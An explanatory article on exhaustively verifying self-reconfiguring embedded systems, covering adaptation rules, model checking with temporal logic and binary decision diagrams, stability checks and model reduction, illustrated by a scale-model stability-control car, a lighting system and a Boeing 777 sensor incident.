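# Verifying every configuration a self-reconfiguring system can reach

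## What it means to check every configuration

A self-reconfiguring system is a machine or program that changes how it does its job while it runs. Modern cars contain many of them. For example, vehicle stability control, which uses the brakes to keep a car from spinning, depends on the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning about its vertical axis. A sensor normally measures this, but if the sensor fails, the software can estimate the yaw rate from the steering angle and the car's speed, and stability control keeps working with the estimate. Before such a car reaches the road, its engineers want to know every configuration its software can reach and whether all of them are acceptable. Methods from computer science can often answer both questions completely, at least for a model of the system.

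In *Model-Based Development of an Adaptive Vehicle Stability Control System*, Adler, Schaefer and Schuele (2008) describe a system of this kind that they built on a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car. They rejected two simpler responses to a failed sensor, shutting down and duplicating the hardware. Shutting down is a poor option because one software component usually serves several functions that have to keep running. Duplicating the hardware costs too much in a mass-produced car, and it does not always help. For example, an accelerometer on a slope measures gravity along with the car's acceleration, and a second accelerometer of the same kind would make the same error. Calculating the acceleration from speed and yaw rate avoids this error.

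Adaptation can also reduce cost. Schneider, Schuele and Trapp observed in *Verifying the Adaptation Behavior of Embedded Systems* (2006) that many applications need only a few of their parts at any given moment, so a system that adapts to the situation can use less hardware. Bosch's electronic stability program was already reconfiguring itself on the road by then.

### Configurations, states and the reachable set

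A *configuration* is one of the alternative ways a component, or a whole system, can do its job. An *adaptation* is a change from one configuration to another while the system runs, and an *adaptation rule* is the condition under which a component takes up a given configuration. The yaw-rate component in the scale car has six configurations, including one in which it is off, but the simplified version used here has five. Suppose that on every cycle the component checks the rules below in order and takes up the first configuration whose rule holds, and that the car's speed comes only from the rear-wheel sensors.

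| Configuration | Adaptation rule | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | the yaw-rate sensor works | 8 |
| Steering | the steering-angle and rear-wheel sensors work | 2 |
| Rear wheels | the rear-wheel sensors work | 2 |
| Lateral | the lateral accelerometer and rear-wheel sensors work | 0 |
| Off | none (always holds) | 4 |

A component's *adaptation space* is a graph with a dot for each configuration and an arrow for each possible adaptation. Schüle (2007), in *Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*, also treats a path along the arrows as a sequence of adaptations. Arrows run in both directions between any two of Measured, Steering, Rear wheels and Off, because sensors can fail and recover in any order. Lateral has arrows leading out but none leading in, because any situation that satisfies its rule also satisfies the rule for Rear wheels, which is higher in the list. The car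 can therefore never use Lateral as a fallback.

A *state* is the values of all the system's variables at one moment. This component depends on four yes-or-no facts, one for each kind of sensor, so it has 2⁴ = 16 states. The last column of the table shows how they divide among the configurations. Eight states share the configuration Measured, but they differ in what happens next. If the yaw-rate sensor fails while everything else works, the component switches to Steering, but if the rear-wheel sensors have already failed, it switches to Off.

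The *reachable set* is the set of states, or of configurations, that the system can reach from its starting state. Here, if every sensor is working at the start, the system can reach all 16 states and four of the five configurations.

Five lines of rules are easy to read through, but real systems combine many components, and n components with k configurations each give up to kⁿ combinations. Four components with five configurations each give up to 625, and ten give up to nearly ten million. The scale car has 28 components with 70 configurations among them. However those 70 are divided, they yield fewer than a hundred billion combinations, yet Adler, Schaefer and Schuele counted about 5 × 10¹⁸ reachable states, an average of at least fifty million per combination. A program checking a billion states a second would need about 160 years to check them all.

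A full-size car has even more configurations. Adler (2013), in *A model-based approach for exploring the space of adaptation behaviors*, put the possible system configurations of an electronic stability program at more than 10⁷². That figure is for configurations that designers could choose to build, and Adler wrote the thesis to help them select a manageable set in advance.

### Faults in the order of events

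Checking the scale car's 70 configurations one at a time would take little work, but it would miss the faults peculiar to adaptive systems. When a component adapts, the quality of the data it passes on changes, which can make the components that receive the data adapt too. According to Schneider and colleagues, it is not unusual for a single sensor fault to set off a chain reaction that affects more than 80% of a system's services. Such a chain might never stop, or it might leave two components in incompatible configurations.

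For example, the scale car's software can derive lateral acceleration from the yaw rate, and the yaw rate from lateral acceleration. Either calculation is reasonable alone, but if both run at once, each takes its input from the other and neither is based on a measurement. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele therefore added a rule that the yaw-rate component may use lateral acceleration only when a sensor has measured it. Their first design still had a different fault. The configuration that estimated the yaw rate from the front wheels never stayed active for more than one cycle, because interactions with other components switched the yaw-rate component to its steering-based configuration on the next cycle. They thought this fault might not be critical to safety, but nobody could have found it by inspecting the front-wheel calculation.

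A fault of order reached airline service. On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up at about 38,000 feet, rose to about 41,000, and slowed from 270 knots to 158 while the stall warning went off. The crew flew it back by hand and landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to the unit that supplied acceleration values to the flight computers. The unit had six accelerometers and software for leaving out broken ones, and the trouble built up in steps:

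1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed and began to give erroneously high values. The unit stopped using it.
2. The unit's power went off and on again, as it did whenever the aircraft's electrical system shut down. The maintenance computer still held a record of the failure, but the unit's start-up software did not read it.
3. In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded number 6 and let number 5 back into the calculation.

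The designers had intended the unit to keep running without using a broken accelerometer. The error was in how it switched from one such configuration to the next. The Bureau found that the manufacturers had checked all the features of the navigation software during certification, but no test reproduced this order of events because the tests followed the original design requirements, which did not include it.

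Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, argue that fault tolerance helped conceal the problem. The aircraft flew normally on its remaining sensors, so the crew had no sign of the first failure and the airline could put off the repair. They do not conclude that designers should give up redundancy, which also made the upset less severe. But like the yaw-rate component above, the 777 had for years been in a configuration that looked healthy while a hidden part of its state determined what the next failure would do.

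### Model checking and temporal logic

A test follows one sequence of events, whereas *model checking* automatically checks a stated property over all the reachable states of a model, and so over every sequence the model allows. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) credits the method to Clarke and Emerson and, independently, to Queille and Sifakis, who proposed it in the 1980s. An engineer supplies the property and a model, which consists of variables, their starting values and the rules that lead from one state to the next. The program either confirms the property or finds that it fails, in which case it typically returns a sequence of steps that breaks it. According to Katoen's *Model Checking* (2019), the method requires a behavioural model of the system, normally a finite one.

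Engineers write the properties in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. It treats each possible run of the system as a path from state to state. The letter G means "at every moment on the path" and F means "at some moment on the path". In front of these, A means "on all paths" and E means "on at least one path". Three combinations do most of the work:

- AG φ, "always φ": φ holds in every reachable state. Such a φ is an *invariant*. For the cut-down yaw-rate component, "the configuration is not Lateral" is one.
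- AF φ, "eventually φ": whatever happens, φ comes true at some point. "Eventually Off" is false of the component, since its sensors may never fail.
- EF φ, "it remains possible that φ": at least one path leads to φ. "It remains possible that the component goes to Off" is true.

Engineers can nest these. With c for the current configuration, AG(c = Off → EF c ≠ Off) means that whenever the component is off, some path leads to another configuration. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the component will come back on. The property holds for the yaw-rate component if the modeller assumed that sensors can recover, but it fails if the model treats every failure as permanent, because a component that has gone to Off then stays there.

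Adler, Schaefer and Schuele checked 151 general properties of the scale car, of these kinds: no component gets stuck in Off, every configuration remains reachable at all times, every component is always in one of its defined configurations, and every configuration can last more than a moment. Checking them all took less than three minutes on a desktop computer with 512 megabytes of memory. The checker takes three minutes instead of 160 years because it works on large sets of states at once, with each set written as a compact formula. *Stability*, the property that the chain of adaptations ends once the inputs stop changing, took longer because checking it requires the complete system, while the other properties require only the relevant parts.

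Some models are still too large, so engineers simplify them. One way is to compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. For example, if engineers ignore the order of the rules in the table and let the component take up any configuration whose rule holds, Lateral appears to be reachable. An invariant that holds across all five configurations also holds across the four that are really reachable, so the proof is still valid. If the only violation occurs in Lateral, the checker has raised a false alarm, which someone has to investigate.

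The inference works in only one direction. For example, "It remains possible that the component goes to Lateral" is true of the simplified version but false of the original. Adler, Schaefer and colleagues (2007), in *From Model-Based Design to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*, therefore based the correctness proofs for their simplifications on statements about all paths. Other simplifications lose nothing. If the rules only test whether an input is at least 50, a model that replaces the number with "low" (below 50) or "high" (50 or above) gives the same answers as the original.

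### The model and the machine

A successful check is a proof about a model, and it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether the built system behaves like that model. The lecture slides *Quest for correctness* describe model-based verification as "only as good as the model of the system".

The scale car shows two ways the gap can arise. First, its adaptation rules work on quality labels that travel with the data, such as "measured" or "unavailable". If a sensor drifts while its label still reads "measured", the model shows the component in a good configuration while the car steers using a wrong value. Second, the verified properties don't cover the functional code. One property states that if the driver's steering input is available and the steering servo works, the component that limits the steering angle is not in Off. Proving this establishes that the limiter is switched on under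 those conditions, but not that it computes the right angle. The engineers deliberately separated the adaptation behaviour from the functional code so that they could check the former before anyone had written the latter. The functional code still needs a separate check.

The 777 had a similar gap. Its flight computer contained a safeguard against anomalous outputs from the acceleration unit. Analysis and testing during development had indicated that such outputs could not occur and that the safeguard was no longer necessary. The manufacturer kept it anyway, and it helped prevent a more severe upset when the outputs did occur in 2005. An argument that something cannot happen may have left something out, which makes it a weak reason for removing protection. Model checking would have had the same weakness, because it could have exposed the fault only if the model had included the power cycle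 and what the unit retained across it. The property to check would then be short: AG(accelerometer 5 has failed → the unit does not use accelerometer 5).

### What exhaustive checking requires

All of this depends on three things that people have to supply. The first is a stated set of alternatives. The scale car's designers fixed its 70 configurations before it ran, but a language model comes with no such list, because its behaviour changes with the text it reads.

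Checking every configuration also requires stated rules for changing between the alternatives. Adler and colleagues consider an explicit model of the adaptation behaviour a prerequisite for verifying it. Some adaptive systems instead work out their valid configurations at runtime and select whichever scores best on an objective function. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele judge this too slow for real-time control, and they say the complexity of the computation severely limits analysis beforehand.

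Finally, it must be possible to state the property using the model's variables, as in "the steering limiter is not in Off when its input and servo are available." To state "the car handles safely" this way, an engineer would first have to decide which conditions on which variables count as safe handling.

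## From adaptation rules to a computed set of reachable configurations

Mario Trapp, Rasmus Adler and their colleagues at the University of Kaiserslautern and the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed a method that computes the set of reachable configurations from written adaptation rules. They call its modelling part MARS, for Methodologies and Architectures for Runtime Adaptive Systems. They used it for the scale car and for a smaller room-lighting system whose rules are short enough to follow step by step.

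Writing down the adaptation behaviour of a large system as a whole is hardly feasible, because a system-wide rule would have to take account of every component, and a change to one component could force engineers to rewrite all the rules. In MARS, engineers write the rules for one component at a time, and those rules may refer only to information that arrives at that component. A program can then compute the behaviour of the whole system from the components' rules and the connections between them.

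### Signals that carry a quality description

Local rules need some information about where their inputs came from, which MARS supplies through quality labels attached to the data. Each label, or quality description, contains a *mode*, which names the method that produced the value, and optional *attributes*, which grade the result in a way suited to that method.

For example, the signal "occupancy" has the data value yes if anyone is in the room. In the example by Schneider and colleagues, this value can come from motion detectors or from light barriers at the door, and each source has its own mode. The motion mode has an attribute called the reaction point, which runs from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. At 0 the detector registers only movements of the whole body, at 1 it also registers arms and legs, and at 2 it registers facial expressions.

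A mode is more useful to the engineer of the next component than a single measure for all signals, because each method has known weaknesses. For example, motion detectors miss a person who sits still, so if the occupancy value comes from one, the light control should wait a while before it turns off the lights. A single measure, such as relative error, also would not work for every signal. Adler and colleagues point out that relative error makes little sense for a yes-or-no value.

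MARS also lets components send quality descriptions in the opposite direction to the data. For example, the light control sends a brightness value to the lamp, but its configuration depends on whether the lamp can still dim or can only switch on and off, so the lamp sends a quality description back along the same connection.

### Guards, priorities and influence rules

Each configuration of a component has a *guard*, which is a yes-or-no condition on the qualities of the component's signals, and a *priority*. When several guards hold at once, the component takes up the configuration with the highest priority. Guard and priority together make up the adaptation rule. Schneider and colleagues give these rules for the component that detects occupancy:

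| Configuration | Priority | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 4 | the camera image is available |
| Transponder | 3 | a transponder signal is available |
| Motion | 2 | the motion signal is available and its reaction point is above 0 |
| Off | 1 | none (always holds) |

A configuration also has *influence rules*, which set the quality of the component's output. In Motion, a reaction point above 1 gives the output the mode "occupancy", since a detector that sensitive is nearly as good as one that detects the person. Otherwise the output gets the mode "motion" along with the reaction point. One adaptation leads to another through influence rules, because the next component's guards test the qualities these rules set.

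Qualities can adjust a component without changing its configuration. In Motion, the occupancy component treats the room as empty after a time without movement equal to round((2 − r)/2 × 600), where r is the detector's reaction point. This time is 450 for r = 0.5, 300 for r = 1 and 0 for r = 2. These are different states within the same configuration.

### What happens in one cycle

The rules leave open when each component sees the others' changes, and the answer affects which states are reachable. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter (2006), in *Using Abstraction in Modular Verification of Synchronous Adaptive Systems*, settled this with a mathematical definition, and the synchronous adaptive systems of their title became the formal version of MARS. They allow only configurations fixed in advance, on the grounds that this makes a system predictable and easier to analyse. Every component has a functional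 part, which computes data, and a separate adaptation part, which selects the configuration. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. Every component reads its inputs. Inputs from outside the system are current, but inputs from other components date from the previous cycle.
2. All components take a step at the same time. In each of them the adaptation part selects the highest-priority configuration whose guard holds and computes the output qualities. The selected configuration then computes the output data.
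3. The components at the edge of the system write their results to its outputs.

The definition also allows rules that depend on earlier cycles. In Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter's example, a component chooses between a precise sensor that sometimes performs very badly and a less precise one that never does. It switches to the second sensor when the confidence value of the first has stayed below 50 for more than two cycles in a row, and it switches back after three cycles in a row above 100. The component has only two configurations, but its state also includes the counters for those cycles. The engineers wanted to prove that the confidence of the system's output never stays below 50 for more than two cycles, because the device it drives might otherwise break down. Listing the two configurations would not be enough to prove this, because it also depends on the counters.

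### The lighting system, cycle by cycle

The lighting scenario comes from Schneider and colleagues. The camera fails first and the dimmer fails later. Suppose that there is no transponder signal and that the motion detector has a reaction point of 1. Under the order of events above, the system then goes through these cycles:

| Cycle | Event | Occupancy detection | Light control | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
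| 0 | none | Camera | adjusts brightness, delay 0 | dims |
| 1 | camera fails | Motion | adjusts brightness, delay 0 | dims |
| 2 | none | Motion | adjusts brightness, delay 5 | dims |
| 3 | none | Motion | adjusts brightness, delay 5 | dims |
| 4 | dimmer fails | Motion | adjusts brightness, delay 5 | switches only |
| 5 | none | Motion | switches only | switches only |

In cycle 1 the occupancy component detects that the camera image is unavailable, switches to Motion and marks its output with the mode "motion". The light control is still reading the output of cycle 0, so it lengthens its switch-off delay from 0 to 5 only in cycle 2. This lag is harmless because the data value also arrives one cycle late, so the light control never uses a motion detector value as a camera value.

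The system adapts less cleanly when the dimmer fails, because the quality now travels in the opposite direction to the data. In cycle 4 the light control sends one more brightness value for dimming, but the lamp reads it in cycle 5, when it can only switch on and off. The first on-or-off command reaches the lamp in cycle 6. A system can therefore pass through mismatched cycles while moving between two acceptable configurations.

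To check such a system, engineers have to translate its adaptation rules into the input language of a model checker. Schaefer's 2007 slides, *From Model-Based Development to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*, list the drawbacks of translating directly: the models may be very large, the modelling concepts may need restricting, and the checker's abilities limit what can be verified. The group therefore first translates MARS models into synchronous adaptive systems and simplifies them in that form.

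Translation can also introduce errors. Schneider and colleagues printed a program for the occupancy component that doesn't quite match their rules. The influence rule sets the output's mode to "occupancy" when the reaction point is above 1, but the program does so whenever it is above 0. With the detector assumed here, the program would present motion detection as full occupancy detection, and the light control would leave its delay at 0. This may be only a slip in a printed illustration, but a proof about that program would cover different behaviour from what the rules describe.

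### Computing the reachable set

The table follows a single sequence of failures. To cover all sequences, a model checker computes the reachable set in rounds. With I for the set of starting states:

- R₀ = I
- Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ together with every state that some state in Rᵢ can lead to in one cycle
- stop when Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ

A simplified version of the lighting system has two variables: the configuration of the occupancy component (Camera or Motion) and the delay of the light control (0 or 5). If a failed camera stays broken, the system can reach three of the four possible states. The computation starts from (Camera, 0). The first round adds (Motion, 0), the cycle in which the camera has just failed, and the second adds (Motion, 5). The third adds nothing, so the computation stops, and (Camera, 5) is unreachable. If the camera can recover, the second round also adds (Camera, 5), because the light control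 keeps its long delay for one cycle after the picture returns.

The result, called a *least fixpoint*, is the smallest set that contains the starting states and everything its own members can lead to. In a finite model the computation always ends, because the set can only grow and there are finitely many states to add. It usually ends after few rounds. Each state enters the set in the round that matches the length of its shortest route from the start, so the number of rounds depends on how many cycles it takes to reach the most remote state, however many states there are. The model checker runs similar computations for other properties. On the scale car, which has 5 × 10¹⁸ reachable states, Adler, Schaefer and Schuele found that no check of the four general kinds took more than 43 rounds.

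### How a diagram holds a set too large to list

Having few rounds doesn't help if each one has to handle 10¹⁸ states individually. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) put the limit of methods that listed states one by one at about 10⁸ reachable states. They instead stored a set of states as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that represents the condition for membership in the set.

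Suppose a room has a camera with its own power supply and a motion detector with its own power supply. Let a and b stand for "the camera works" and "its supply works", and c and d for the same facts about the detector. Detection is possible when (a and b) or (c and d) holds. The diagram for this condition, which is also the worked example of Burch and colleagues, has one node for each variable and two end points, yes and no:

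- From a, go to b if a is true and to c if it is false.
- From b, go to "yes" if b is true and to c if it is false.
- From c, go to d if c is true and to "no" if it is false.
- From d, go to "yes" if d is true and to "no" if it is false.

You can tell whether a state belongs to the set by following the arrows from node a. The diagram saves space by sharing nodes. The remaining checks are the same whether the camera or its supply has failed, so both routes lead to node c.

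We can also count the members without listing them, by working from the end points back to the start. Half the combinations that reach d end in "yes". At c the share is half of that, a quarter. At b it is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = ⅝, and at a it is ½ × ⅝ + ½ × ¼ = 7⁄16, so seven of the 16 states allow detection. This method visits each node once, which is how engineers can report that a system has 10²⁰ reachable states when no computer has listed them.

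Larger sets save more space. Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* shows that a graph can represent the condition "an odd number of these n variables are true" with only 2n + 1 nodes. For 68 variables, 137 nodes represent a set of 2⁶⁷ members, about 1.5 × 10²⁰.

Bryant also proved that every set has exactly one diagram, provided that engineers fix the order of the variables and the program merges all duplicate parts and drops nodes whose two arrows lead to the same place. Two rounds have therefore produced the same set if and only if they have produced the same diagram, so the program can decide whether to stop by comparing diagrams. In the implementation of Burch and colleagues, this comparison takes constant time, whatever the size of the set.

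The program also computes successors on diagrams. It stores the *transition relation*, the set of all pairs of a state and a possible next state, as one diagram over two copies of the variables. To take a step from the set Rᵢ, it keeps the pairs whose first member is in Rᵢ, removes the variables of the first member, and renames those of the second. To remove a variable v from a condition, it forms "the condition holds with v true, or it holds with v false". The work grows with the sizes of the diagrams, and a diagram can be small even when the set it represents is enormous. Burch and colleagues verified a simple processor circuit with about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states, and Schaefer lists about 10¹⁵⁶ for an unreduced traction-control model.

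None of this is guaranteed, because the size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Take the condition "in at least one of n pairs, both members are true". If the two members of each pair are adjacent in the order, the diagram needs 2n + 2 nodes. If all the first members come before all the second members, it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹, because each combination of first members requires a separate path. For 20 pairs, that is 42 nodes versus about two million. Bryant reports that a person who understands the problem can generally choose a good order, although finding the best one is computationally hard.

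For some conditions, the diagrams become too large under every order. Bryant proved that the diagrams for multiplying two whole numbers grow exponentially with the number of binary digits, whatever the order, and he found them impractical above about ten digits. The diagrams are therefore less suited to functional code, which is often full of arithmetic, than to adaptation rules, which mostly compare labels such as "available" and "motion" and which the diagrams handle well.

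### The general checks as formulas

Once the reachable set is computed, it is easy to check that no reachable state violates an invariant. Adler and colleagues wrote three properties that make sense for any component. Here c is the component's current configuration and k₁ to kₙ are its defined configurations.

- AG(c = Off → EF c ≠ Off): the component never gets stuck in Off.
- AG(EF c = k₁ ∧ … ∧ EF c = kₙ): every configuration always remains reachable.
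- AG(c = k₁ ∨ … ∨ c = kₙ): no undefined configuration occurs.

A talk by Adler and colleagues adds a fourth, the one the scale car's first design failed: for each configuration kᵢ, EF EG c = kᵢ. This means the system can reach a state from which the component can stay in kᵢ indefinitely.

Formulas with EF need a second, backward computation. To find all states from which the component can reach Camera, the checker starts with the states in which the component is in Camera, adds every state that can lead to one of them in one cycle, and repeats until it finds no new states. The second property holds if the result contains every reachable state and the same is true for every other configuration. In the cut-down lighting system with a permanent camera failure, the property fails because no path leads from (Motion, 5) back to Camera. The property holds if the camera can recover.

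The full occupancy component passed this check for all five of its configurations: camera, transponder, motion, counting people at the door, and off. The model must therefore have allowed a failed camera to work again.

The second property implies the first for any component with more than one configuration. The third holds almost by construction when Off covers every case the other guards leave, so a violation would more likely come from a mistake in the translation than in the rules. Checking the third property on the scale car took by far the least computation of the four, with two rounds for each check.

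Other properties are specific to one application. For the lighting system, Adler and colleagues proved that whenever the lamp is available and the desired brightness is above zero, the light will be on in the next cycle: AG(lamp available ∧ brightness > 0 → AX light on), where AX means "on all paths, at the next moment". This formula concerns functional behaviour, so checking it requires a model that includes data values as well as qualities.

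### Whether the adaptations come to an end

None of these properties rules out a chain of adaptations that never stops. The talk by Adler and colleagues gives an example with two components of a car, one that calculates the yaw rate and one that calculates the speed. Each can use either the wheel sensors or the other component's value. Both keep switching between these two sources even when the inputs are constant.

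A simple rule is enough to cause this. Suppose each component uses the other's value if that value came directly from the wheels, and otherwise uses the wheels itself. If both start with the wheels, each switches to the other's value in the next cycle. Neither value then comes directly from the wheels, so both switch back a cycle later, and this repeats indefinitely. The same rule also allows two stable arrangements, in which one component uses the wheels and the other uses that component's value. Whether the system is stable therefore depends on which states it can reach, as well as on the rules.

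The formula for stability is AG(G φᵢₙ → F G φₛₒ), where φᵢₙ means that the inputs stay the same for one cycle, and φₛₒ means that the state variables and outputs do. If the inputs stay the same from some point on, the state variables and outputs eventually stop changing too. The formula belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), a different temporal logic from that of the general checks, in which an A or E stands directly in front of every G and F. Standard procedures can check it, but they need two nested computations, and each round of the outer one reruns the inner one.

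The stability theorem of Adler and colleagues replaces the nested computations with two separate ones. The first is the ordinary reachable set R. The second finds U, the set of states from which change can continue forever under constant inputs:

1. From the transition relation, delete every transition in which an input changes and every transition from a state to itself.
2. Start with the set of all states, reachable or not.
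3. Remove each state that has no remaining transition to a state still in the set.
4. Repeat step 3 until it removes nothing. What is left is U.

The theorem states that the system is stable if and only if R and U have no state in common. From any state in U, the system can keep following the remaining transitions forever. Each of these transitions leaves the inputs unchanged but leads to a different state, so something other than the inputs keeps changing. Conversely, if a run has constant inputs and its outputs never settle, removing the cycles in which nothing changes leaves an endless path of such transitions.

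Their five-state example has one input, a, and one other variable, b, which serves as state and output. The system starts in s₀.

| State | Input a | Output b | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | true | false | s₁ |
| s₁ | false | true | s₂ |
| s₂ | true | true | s₂ |
| s₃ | true | false | s₄ |
| s₄ | true | true | s₃ |

The reachable set grows from {s₀} to {s₀, s₁} and then to {s₀, s₁, s₂}, where it stops. The second computation excludes the transitions from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂ because the input changes, and the one from s₂ to itself because nothing changes. Only the transitions between s₃ and s₄ remain, so U = {s₃, s₄}. The two sets do not overlap, so the system is stable. It contains an endless alternation, with b switching on and off while a stays true, but no run from s₀ reaches it. If s₁ could also lead to s₃, the same alternation would make the system unstable. The checker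 could then stop early, because one reachable state in U is enough to prove instability.

The theorem holds only if any two different states differ in at least one variable, a condition its statement omits. If two states had identical values and led to each other, the procedure would report endless change even though no variable ever changed. The example breaks this condition, since s₀ and s₃ have the same values, as do s₂ and s₄. The result is still correct because the states that alternate, s₃ and s₄, differ in b. The problem cannot arise in the group's software, where a state is a combination of values.

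This definition of stability is also strict because it covers all state variables and outputs. A warning light that blinks under constant inputs would count as unstable. Engineers who want to know whether the adaptations stop get a clearer answer from a model that contains only the adaptation part.

### How long the checks took

The first published version of the lighting system had three components (occupancy detection, light control and an alarm), each with up to five configurations. Schneider and colleagues checked 23 of its properties in less than two seconds altogether.

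A year later, Adler and colleagues modelled the system again, with the lamp as a fourth component. This version had 108 variables and about 1.5 × 10²⁰ reachable states. Even with only two possible values each, the variables would allow about 3 × 10³² combinations, two trillion times as many. Each general check took less than one second.

The group also compared models with and without functional behaviour. Building the transition relation took about one second for the general checks, which need only the adaptation part, and 92 seconds for five properties that involve functional behaviour. Checking those five then took only a few seconds. Adler and colleagues conclude that separating adaptation from function speeds up verification considerably. The comparison fits Bryant's finding about arithmetic, although they did not measure which parts of the functional model caused the delay.

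For stability, the standard LTL procedure needed 39 rounds and 130 seconds, while the new procedure needed 9 rounds and less than one second. Both procedures check the same property of the same model, so the faster result is just as certain.

These results cover one small system, modelled by the same people who designed the method. They are good evidence that the method works from start to finish, taking local rules and producing a proof about more states than anyone could list. But they don't show how many mistakes such checks catch in practice, since the group reported no design fault in the lighting system. The scale car is better evidence on that question, because the checks exposed a fault there.

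The scale car also shows that the number of states is a poor predictor of the effort required. The car has about a thirtieth as many reachable states as the lighting system, yet its stability check took 1,723 seconds, nearly half an hour, even with the new procedure. The standard procedure had not finished after an hour. The check had to cover all 28 of the car's components at once, compared with four in the lighting system.

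## Reducing the number of configurations to check

The scale car's stability check was slow because it had to include everything, but engineers can speed up many other checks. They can merge values, drop parts, check components separately or cover many variants in one search, and under the right conditions the result still holds for the full system. They can also build fewer configurations. Some systems use machine learning to choose which configurations to check, but then the check is no longer exhaustive.

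### Merging values

*Data abstraction* replaces the values of a variable with a few groups of values. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter needed it for their component that switches from a precise but erratic sensor to a steadier one. The component reads confidence values that can be any whole number, so the model has infinitely many states, and model checkers can generally handle only finitely many. But the rules and the property compare these values only with 50 and 100, so the researchers grouped them into low (50 or less), medium (above 50 and up to 100) and high (above 100).

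A proof that no run of the reduced model breaks a property also holds for the original model under three conditions. Every starting state of the original must correspond to a starting state of the reduced model. Whenever the original can move from one state to another, the reduced model must be able to move between the corresponding groups of states. These two conditions ensure that every run of the original has a counterpart in the reduced model. Finally, no group can mix states that satisfy the property with states that violate it.

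The model's calculations must also work on groups of values. In the sensor example, a second component passes on the smaller of two confidence values. The smaller of "low" and "high" is "low", whichever numbers they stand for, so this step loses no precision. Arithmetic can lose precision. Schaefer gives the example y = x + 5, with each number replaced by its sign. If x is positive, so is y. But if x is negative, y may be negative, zero or positive, and the reduced model has to allow all three. This makes it an over-approximation, with the usual risk of false alarms.

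### Dropping parts that cannot matter

*Slicing* removes the parts of a model that cannot affect the property being checked. A slicing tool starts with the variables in the property, adds every variable that helps to determine one of them, and repeats this until it finds no more. Then it deletes the rest. *Cone-of-influence reduction* applies the same idea to the model checker's internal representation of the system.

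It helps to slice the model before translating it, because its components still have separate adaptation and functional parts. If a property concerns only configurations, and the adaptation rules read only quality labels, the slicer can delete all the functional code without analysing it.

This kind of reduction causes no false alarms. The deleted variables never influence the remaining ones, and they cannot halt the system, because every component can fall back on Off. The original and reduced models can therefore match each other step for step. Schaefer presents a theorem guaranteeing that every temporal-logic property then carries over, including those about what remains possible.

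Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter tried several versions of slicing on the scale car in *Slicing for model reduction in adaptive embedded systems development* (2008). Adler, Schaefer and Schüle reproduced the average results in a talk. The last column covers three safety properties, one of which is that the steering limiter stays on when its input and servo are available.

| What the program removed | Variables left | Time to reduce | General checks | Safety properties |
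|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 232 | none | 9.22 s | 263.35 s |
| Functional code | 148 | 0.007 s | 2.78 s | 143.12 s |
| Irrelevant components | 112 | 0.140 s | 2.10 s | 9.57 s |
| Functional code, then irrelevant components | 48 | 0.043 s | 1.53 s | 12.03 s |
| Every irrelevant variable | 38 | 0.043 s | 1.49 s | 11.90 s |

The most thorough version removed 84% of the variables in less than 0.05 seconds and cut the time to check the safety properties by 95%. Yet these properties were quicker to check on the model with 112 variables than on the one with 38, because the larger model's decision diagrams happened to be compact. The researchers note that nobody can efficiently predict this compactness in advance.

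Schaefer's figures for a traction-control system also show that computing time is not proportional to the number of states. Slicing cut the model from 522 variables to 96, and the number of reachable states from about 10¹⁵⁶ to about 10²⁸. Computing time fell only by a factor of about 13, presumably because the diagrams already stored the larger set of states compactly.

Slicing saves little when everything in a system depends on everything else, and it cannot help with stability. A faulty slicing program could also delete something relevant, so Schaefer's group has the program write a proof script for each reduction, and a separate theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, checks the script.

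### Checking components under assumptions

Even after slicing, the states of the remaining components can combine in many ways. Two components with 1,000 states each have up to a million combinations, but if engineers can check the components separately, they have only 2,000 states to cover. Checking them separately is hard because each component's behaviour depends on what it receives from the others. In *assume-guarantee* checking, engineers state an assumption about a component's inputs and prove that the component has some property whenever the assumption holds. They then have to show that the rest of the system, or the environment, satisfies the assumption.

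Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter used this approach to prove that the confidence of their system's output is never low for more than two cycles in a row:

1. The second component outputs the smaller of two confidence values, one from the first component and one from a third sensor.
2. Assume that the third sensor's confidence is never low. The output is then low only when the first component's value is low, so it is enough to check the first component.
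3. Assume that the steadier of the first component's two sensors is never low either. If the precise sensor is low for a third cycle, the component switches to the steadier one, and its value is no longer low.

A model checker can confirm the last step for every sequence of sensor values, using a model of the first component alone.

The reduction depends on assumptions that someone has to justify. The model doesn't support the assumptions about the sensors, so they need evidence from the hardware, and that evidence has to match what the proof assumes. The paper's description and proof differ slightly on this point. In the description, the confidence of the steadier sensor never falls *below* 50, but the proof assumes that it stays *above* 50. A sensor that always reports exactly 50 fits the description, but the reduced model counts 50 as low, so the proof does not cover it.

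Assumptions can also support each other in a circle, as the scale car's calculations of yaw rate and lateral acceleration do. Each holds if the other does, but neither has independent support.

Constraints on the environment can be more complicated than "this sensor is never low". *Model-based verification of adaptive embedded systems under environment constraints* (2009) gives a method for turning a check under such a constraint into an ordinary model-checking problem. A standard way to do this is to connect the component to an artificial environment that can do anything the constraint allows. If a property about all paths holds in the artificial environment, it holds in every real environment that respects the constraint.

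### Presenting many combinations as a few

*Component-based modeling and verification of dynamic adaptation in safety-critical embedded systems* (Adler, Schaefer and colleagues, 2011) describes how engineers can reduce the number of configurations to consider as they design a system. They combine several components into a *hierarchical component* and group the combinations of their configurations into a small number of outer configurations. Anyone who uses the hierarchical component in a larger system has to consider only its outer configurations, and can group these again at the next level.

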